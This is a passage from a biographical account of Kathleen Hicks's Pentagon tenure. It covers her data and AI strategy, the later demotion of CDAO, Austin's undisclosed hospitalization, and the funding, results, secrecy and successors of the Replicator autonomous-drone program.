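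The last of her main AI policies, the *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy*, appeared in November 2023 and replaced separate strategies for AI and data. It called for better data and infrastructure, more outside partners and fewer internal obstacles, and it required CDAO to write an implementation plan with measures of progress. CDAO prepared the strategy, and Hicks published it and presented it to the press. "We are mindful of AI's potential dangers and determined to avoid them", she said (Robertson and Demarest, 2023, *Pentagon debuts new data and AI strategy after Biden's executive order*). She said humans would remain responsible for lethal force and in control of all decisions about nuclear weapons. She also said the department had found more than 180 possible uses for generative AI, although commercial models did not yet meet its standards.

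Much of this structure remained after she left, in weaker form. In August 2025, her successor, Steve Feinberg, placed CDAO under the under secretary for research and engineering, so its head no longer reported to the deputy secretary. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had been the first director of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, thought it signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters said it would bring AI research closer to its use in the field. The department remained enthusiastic about AI, and a strategy issued in January 2026 called for an "AI first" force.

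Work on responsible AI suffered more, and in October 2026 GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that CDAO lacked the staff to do it. The division responsible had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*), and 29 of the 64 tasks in the 2022 plan were unfinished in April. The working council Hicks had created did not meet between late 2024 and August 2025 because, officials said, they were busy with other matters, including guidance on generative AI. The meetings stopped while Hicks was still in office, so the change of administration cannot explain all of this.

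Hicks used "responsible AI" to mean a set of checks on the military's own conduct. Under the January 2026 strategy, as GAO described it, the term instead means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

Her biography at Harvard's Belfer Center says she "tripled investment in artificial intelligence". The department's published AI budget requests roughly doubled, from $874 million for fiscal year 2022 to $1.8 billion for both 2024 and 2025. The increase might be larger under a wider definition of AI, because many weapons programs include AI work under other names, but the biography gives neither a definition nor a starting year.

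### Personnel, sexual assault and climate

Hicks handled personnel policy through the Deputy's Workforce Council, the counterpart of her budget group. Her most contested personnel order, issued in October 2021, required the department's civilian employees to be fully vaccinated against COVID-19 by November 22. Two months after that deadline, a federal judge in Texas blocked the government-wide mandate behind the order. The services together fell about 41,000 people short of their recruiting goals in fiscal year 2023. Officials attributed the shortfall mainly to a strong job market and a shrinking number of young people who were eligible and interested, while Republican critics blamed the vaccine rules and diversity programs.

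In July 2021, Austin accepted the main recommendations of an independent commission on sexual assault in the military and had Hicks plan how to carry them out. Later that year, Congress moved decisions on prosecuting sexual assault and some other serious crimes from commanders to independent military lawyers, who took over in December 2023. Senator Gillibrand, who had pressed Hicks on the issue at her confirmation hearing, objected that the law still left commanders too much power over trials. The department estimated from surveys that about 29,000 service members experienced unwanted sexual contact in 2023, down from nearly 36,000 in 2021. The new prosecutors started work only at the end of that period, so they cannot explain the fall. Researchers at Brown University's Costs of War project argued that the true numbers were two to four times higher.

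She was also one of the department's main advocates for preparing for climate change. She argued that storms and floods were already damaging installations, and that more efficient vehicles and bases would make troops less dependent on fuel convoys, which enemies can attack. The department requested $5.1 billion for this work in fiscal year 2024. Republicans in Congress said the money should go to weapons, while some environmental researchers thought the effort was too small for one of the world's largest institutional consumers of oil. The next administration ended most of this work.

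### Austin's hospitalization

On January 1, 2024, an ambulance took Secretary Austin to Walter Reed, the military hospital outside Washington, with complications from prostate cancer surgery. The next day, after doctors had moved him to intensive care, his staff transferred some of his authorities to Hicks, who was on vacation in Puerto Rico with secure communications equipment. They did not tell her why, but such transfers were routine when a secretary was traveling or out of contact. She carried out some of his duties without knowing he was in the hospital.

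Hicks and the White House learned on January 4 that Austin was in the hospital. She began preparing public statements and a return to Washington, then learned that Austin would resume his duties the following day. The department told Congress and the public about the hospitalization on January 5, and Biden did not learn of Austin's cancer until January 9.

The secrecy mattered because the chain of command runs from the president through the secretary to the combatant commanders. On January 4, an American drone strike in Baghdad killed a militia leader. The Pentagon said that Biden and Austin had approved the operation before Austin entered the hospital. But if a new crisis had required a decision in those first two days, neither Biden nor Hicks would have known that he might need to call her instead of Austin.

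An internal review in February 2024 found no sign of ill intent. It attributed the failure to medical privacy, a fast-changing situation and staff who were reluctant to share what they knew. Critics in Congress pointed out that Austin's own subordinates had conducted it. The department's independent inspector general was more critical in January 2025, the month Hicks left office, concluding that the handling of the episode had not harmed operations but had unnecessarily increased the risks to national security. Both reviews focused mainly on how Austin and his staff had shared information. By the time of the second review, the department had changed its rules so that a notice of transfer gives the reason. When Austin returned to the hospital on February 11, 2024, and Hicks again took over his duties, the department told the White House, Congress and the public the same day.

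## What was Replicator, did it work, and what has she done since?

On August 28, 2023, Hicks announced Replicator, the decision she is best known for. She promised to field "multiple thousands" of attritable autonomous systems, in domains such as air and sea, within 18 to 24 months. Unlike most Pentagon reforms, Replicator had a public number and deadline, so outsiders could check whether she had kept her promise.

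### Numbers and the valley of death

The pledge was a response to China, which has more ships, missiles and people than the United States could easily match in the western Pacific. General David Berger, a former commandant of the Marine Corps, said at a Brookings panel, *Replicator and Beyond* (2025), that by about 2019 he had concluded that the United States could not out-build China and was losing much of its technological lead. Autonomous machines were a way for a smaller force to be in more places.

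American companies were not ready to make drones in quantity. According to Hicks and Sherman, the Chinese firm DJI controlled nearly all of the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts. The military services had also been slow to want drones. Hicks had watched the Navy scale back a carrier-based drone designed to scout and strike, which became a refueling tanker. She and Sherman allowed that this may have been the right decision but thought it fitted a pattern of resistance.

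A company with a good idea could often get money for a prototype. Hicks was trying to solve the next problem, getting from a working prototype to production at scale. Robert Gates had done this in wartime, when he pushed tens of thousands of mine-resistant vehicles to troops in Iraq and Afghanistan. But Hicks didn't have Gates's advantages, which were an almost unlimited budget and a vehicle that needed no new technology.

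### How officials chose the systems

Hicks's adviser Joy Shanaberger developed the plan in the summer of 2023, under the working titles "Trojan Horse" and "The Thing". On launch day Hicks signed a charter that raised the existing Innovation Steering Group to her level, with Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, as co-chair. The group would work on one gap in military capability at a time, spending 18 months on each. A gap qualified if it affected several services, was closing too slowly, needed a solution within a single five-year budget plan, and might close faster with commercial technology.

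The department's senior leaders had agreed to the charter in advance, but it left out the name Replicator and the first subject, attritable drones. Hicks had seen officials weaken other leaders' ideas before they became public, so she shared these details with only a small circle. The service secretaries' front offices received the full speech the evening before she gave it. This protected the idea but lost some goodwill. She called each service secretary herself before announcing Replicator 2 a year later.

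The selection then went as follows:

1. The combatant commands, above all the one responsible for the Indo-Pacific, said what they needed. The services nominated systems that could meet those needs, many of them already in development.
2. Officials confirmed each requirement together on a secure call. Normally a command, the Joint Staff and a service do this in turn, passing a memo from office to office. Choosing systems can take one to two years that way.
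3. Other staff worked out how many units a factory could build, at what price, and whether an existing contract would cover the purchase.
4. The steering group met for the first time in late September 2023, and Hicks approved the first batch of systems in December.

The Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that buys and adapts commercial technology, coordinated the work. Its director, Doug Beck, a former Apple executive, reported directly to the secretary and chaired a monthly working group that cleared obstacles between the steering group's quarterly meetings. Hicks called DIU the "engine room", but the services ran most of the purchases. Aditi Kumar, then DIU's second-ranking official, said at Brookings that DIU could have done more itself, but that this would not have changed how anyone else worked.

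In May 2024 the department named one system from the first batch, the Switchblade 600, a loitering munition (a small drone that circles until it has a target and then dives into it). Hicks approved a second batch that summer, with more emphasis on software to let different kinds of drone communicate and work together. This time the offices that nominated a system had to find the money for it, except for the software. By November 2024 the department had considered more than 500 companies and given contracts to more than 30, three-quarters of them outside the traditional defense industry.

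### A two-year budget and a two-year deadline

Hicks put the cost at about $1 billion, split roughly evenly between fiscal years 2024 and 2025. The main difficulty was the timing, not the amount, which was a very small share of the department's budget.

When Shanaberger made her proposal in June 2023, the department had already sent Congress its 2024 budget request. Money from the 2025 request would arrive in October 2024 at the earliest, 13 months into Replicator's deadline of at most 24 months. Replicator's first year therefore had to run on money that Congress had already provided or was considering. In July, Senate appropriators also refused to give the department blanket authority to start programs outside the normal budget cycle.

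Hicks turned to reprogramming, in which the department moves money from one purpose to another, with Congress's approval above a certain amount. Her staff looked for accounts that would have money left over. At a hearing in October 2023, Representative Mike Gallagher warned against taking money from the long-range missile budget, and Hicks assured him she would not.

| Date | The budget | Replicator |
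|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Congress is still considering the 2024 request | Hicks announces the deadline |
| October 2023 | Fiscal 2024 begins without a defense budget | DIU and the services match systems to needs |
| December 2023 | Stopgap funding continues | Hicks approves the first systems |
| February–March 2024 | The department asks to move money; Congress passes the 2024 budget six months late | Hicks discloses the $1 billion cost |
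| May 2024 | The 2025 request is before Congress | Troops receive the first systems |
| October 2024 | Fiscal 2025 begins; Congress never passes a regular defense budget for it | The second batch is under way |
| July 2025 | A separate spending law provides $500 million for attritable autonomous systems | Less than two months remain |

In March 2024, congressional appropriators bypassed the reprogramming request, which four committees would have had to review. They instead canceled the money in the accounts that Hicks's staff had offered and added it to the 2024 budget lines for Replicator's systems. They acknowledged moving "more than $200,000,000", but Hicks and Sherman wrote that the true figure was higher and that a breakdown would have revealed which kinds of drone the department was buying. DIU separately received $983 million for the year, including some "colorless" money that it could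 spend on either research or purchases.

The two wrote that Replicator needed no money from outside the regular budget process but was planned on the assumption that the process would work. That assumption was weak because Congress had often passed budgets late, and a plan with a two-year deadline should have allowed for another delay.

### Replicator 2

The name was meant to describe a method the department could reuse. In September 2024, Secretary Austin announced that Replicator 2 would defend important bases and concentrations of troops against small drones. He had commanded forces in Iraq, where cheap roadside bombs killed and maimed many Americans, and he saw small drones as a similar threat. Unidentified drones had also been flying over military bases in the United States.

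Hicks and Grady chose the options for Replicator 2 more openly, after the commands, the services and the Joint Staff examined several candidates. Replicator 2 was at an early stage when they handed it over. In August 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth moved its resources to a new counter-drone task force, which announced its "first Replicator 2 purchase" in January 2026.

### Hundreds by the deadline

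On January 10, 2025, in her last major speech as deputy secretary, Hicks said Replicator was still "on track to meet our stated goal". Four days later, *The Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ drone bonanza faces an uncertain future* (Robertson, 2025) described the program's prospects as doubtful.

The best public figure for deliveries comes from T.S. Allen, who directed Replicator 1 at DIU until early summer 2025. He told the Brookings audience that August that his team had delivered "hundreds of drones" and put "thousands more on contract" by the time he left. The department would not confirm this or give a later number. DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* pointed out that hundreds fell short of the goal. Hicks and Sherman, who had no inside information after January 2025, wrote that they could not say whether industry had delivered enough by the deadline, and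 that it might have done so since.

Hicks probably missed her target. She had promised to field the systems, and ordering drones doesn't count as fielding them. For her to keep the promise, manufacturers would have had to deliver well over a thousand drones in the two months or so after Allen left, and the department would have had good reason to announce that. The program's secrecy leaves some room for doubt.

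Replicator had problems besides late funding. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2025 that some systems had proved unreliable, or were too expensive or slow to build in the numbers required. The people who ran the program described similar problems in milder terms. Kumar said DIU had deliberately bet on some unproven companies, and not all of them had achieved what they needed to in two years. She had also thought mainly about hardware at first, but later decided software was the harder problem. She said the work became much more complex once more than about 30 drones had to operate together. Before engineers could develop the software, Allen's team spent about six months gathering test data scattered across the department.

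Price was another weakness. Kumar said that American one-way attack drones still cost $150,000 to $200,000 each and that the target should be $10,000 to $50,000. She also doubted that Replicator's quantities had been large enough to show whether American suppliers could meet wartime demand for components such as batteries.

### Did it change how the Pentagon buys?

Replicator's defenders say the number of drones is the wrong measure. Allen thought its most important effect would be at sea, where it gave the Navy a mandate to buy uncrewed boats from new companies through a faster competition process. He also described an Army brigade commander who had no modern drones when he took command and a year later counted Replicator's among his most lethal weapons. The commander's staff then spent about an hour listing what still needed fixing. Allen said Replicator had taken many units "from zero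 to one", though land forces probably needed ten times what it delivered.

Congress also provided more money. In April 2025, Senator Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Armed Services Committee, proposed spending $5 billion a year on the effort. Hicks and Sherman estimated, from their own knowledge of the budget lines, that the July 2025 spending law put between $4 billion and $8 billion into expanding Replicator 1's capabilities.

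It is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway. Ukraine and Russia were showing every week what cheap drones could do, and Allen said he had joined Replicator out of frustration that American units had so few. The most detailed evidence in Replicator's favor comes from people who ran it. Some of its outside supporters also had a stake in it. When anonymous executives complained to Politico in December 2023 that the plan was disorganized and confusing, a senior executive at the weapons maker Anduril publicly told them to help or be quiet. Anduril's drones were later among those Replicator supplied.

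Hicks and Sherman advised other reformers to set an ambitious but achievable goal, make reform worthwhile for the people who carry it out, lead from the top, stay involved after the launch, and communicate well. The advice on incentives goes back to Hicks's 2008 report on defense governance. The advice on leadership is sound, but it limits how far anyone can repeat the method. When asked whether the department could run 50 Replicators at once, Allen said that a deputy secretary does not have time to direct 50 programs, and that few managers were as good as the ones he had worked with.

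### Secrecy and lethal autonomy

Hicks announced Replicator publicly and then said very little about it. She wanted China to know that the drones were coming but not which ones. Journalists, investors and members of Congress complained. The Congressional Research Service said some members had found it difficult to get information, according to a report quoted by DefenseScoop. It warned that the lack of information could raise doubts about whether the department had properly analyzed Replicator's capabilities and costs.

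Hicks replied that cleared lawmakers and companies could get classified briefings, and that DIU gave several dozen of them to congressional committees, members and staff. She and Sherman also treated two Chinese state television programs, one of which showed Hicks as a hologram, as evidence that Beijing was paying attention. They conceded that disclosing the total cost and the funding plan earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. Some of the delay was accidental, because officials discovered late that DIU had no authority to decide what was classified and another office had to write the rules.

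The secrecy made it harder to answer a more serious objection, that the United States was about to build thousands of machines that could select and kill people on their own. Hicks relied on an existing policy, Directive 3000.09, which applied to Replicator's weapons as it did to others. At Brookings, Allen said he expected that within two years cheap drones would be able to find the weak point on a tank by themselves, while a commander would still decide whether to send them. He thought the commander's decision would matter more over time, because current AI performs poorly in situations unlike its training data. This division of labor is reasonable if the commander knows what the drone will find when it arrives, but outsiders cannot tell how often that will be true of Replicator's drones because most of the details are classified.

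### From Replicator to an Autonomous Warfare Command

In 2025, Replicator 1 moved from DIU to the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), a new organization under US Special Operations Command. An opinion article in Defense One (2026) described the program as "limping along" by then, without a permanent home or steady funding. But Admiral Samuel Paparo, who leads American forces in the Indo-Pacific and was Replicator's main customer, said in December 2025 that it was "very much alive" and that his forces were training with it.

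DAWG received $225.9 million for fiscal 2026. For 2027, the department requested up to $54.6 billion for it in the research budget, about 240 times as much, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026). The Pentagon's acting comptroller put the figure at $53.6 billion. Much of the apparent jump is a change in bookkeeping. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brought together "all unmanned efforts", including training and maintenance, and that DAWG would have up to five years to spend the money. A fairer comparison is with the $13.4 billion that the whole department sought for autonomous systems in 2026, which makes the increase roughly fourfold. The request is still very large, at about 50 times the original cost of Replicator 1.

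Congress may not provide it all. The administration wanted $350 billion of its $1.5 trillion defense budget to come through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass spending bills by a simple majority. Beinart reported in *Coons* (2026) that Senator Chris Coons, the top Democrat on the subcommittee that writes the Senate's defense spending bill, said in November that Congress was out of time for reconciliation. The Senate's bill would move nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into regular funding, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*.

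On June 29, 2026, Hegseth reorganized the Pentagon's drone work again, putting DAWG and the counter-drone task force under a single new office for unmanned systems (Scanlon, 2026, *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services*). The successors to both halves of Replicator now answer to the deputy secretary, as Replicator did. But Hicks had left the buying to the services because she thought earlier centralized efforts had changed little in the services' own offices. The new office can order the services to shift money between programs and can stop a drone from reaching troops, although the largest programs remain outside its control. Centralization may well deliver drones faster, but if Hicks was right, it will do less to change how the services behave once the office is gone.

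Three months later Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It would have some of the powers of a military service and would both buy and use drones, according to Vincent (2026), in *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*. Owen West took leave as director of DIU to lead the planning. A November 30 memo set deadlines of January 7, 2027, for sending the president a nominee to lead the command and October 1, 2027, for the command to begin operating, as Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). Congress must authorize any new combatant command.

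DAWG took over the Replicator program itself. The planned command is less directly connected to Replicator. It has the same aim of cheap drones in large numbers, and its chief planner comes from the office that ran Replicator, but Hegseth presented it as a lesson from Ukraine. It is also a permanent institution with its own commander and career paths, whereas Hicks had insisted that Replicator was not a new organization.

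### Since leaving office

Hicks left the Pentagon on January 20, 2025. By June 2026 she was a senior fellow at Harvard's Belfer Center and a distinguished nonresident fellow at the Chicago Council on Global Affairs, according to the biography in Hicks and Sherman. The biography also describes her as an independent board director and strategic adviser in the private sector but does not name the companies, so readers of her history of Replicator cannot tell whether any of them sell to the Pentagon.

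That history is her fullest public statement since leaving office. She and Sherman argued that China's military modernization had created wartime urgency without the flexible funding that usually comes with a war. They wanted officials to be more careful about what they reveal about new weapons, because China and Russia are so intent on stealing the details. They wrote that the most established defense contractors too often had an unfair advantage over newcomers. On AI, they focused mainly on foundations, saying that the department had needed usable data and cloud computing before it could expect much from autonomous machines.

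They wrote generously about the administration that had replaced them. The Army now plans to buy at least a million drones in two to three years, and they were confident that Replicator had helped lay the foundation for whatever the Army achieves. They also wrote that it was too soon to call Replicator a turning point, and that it might have had "no discernible effect on business-as-usual".
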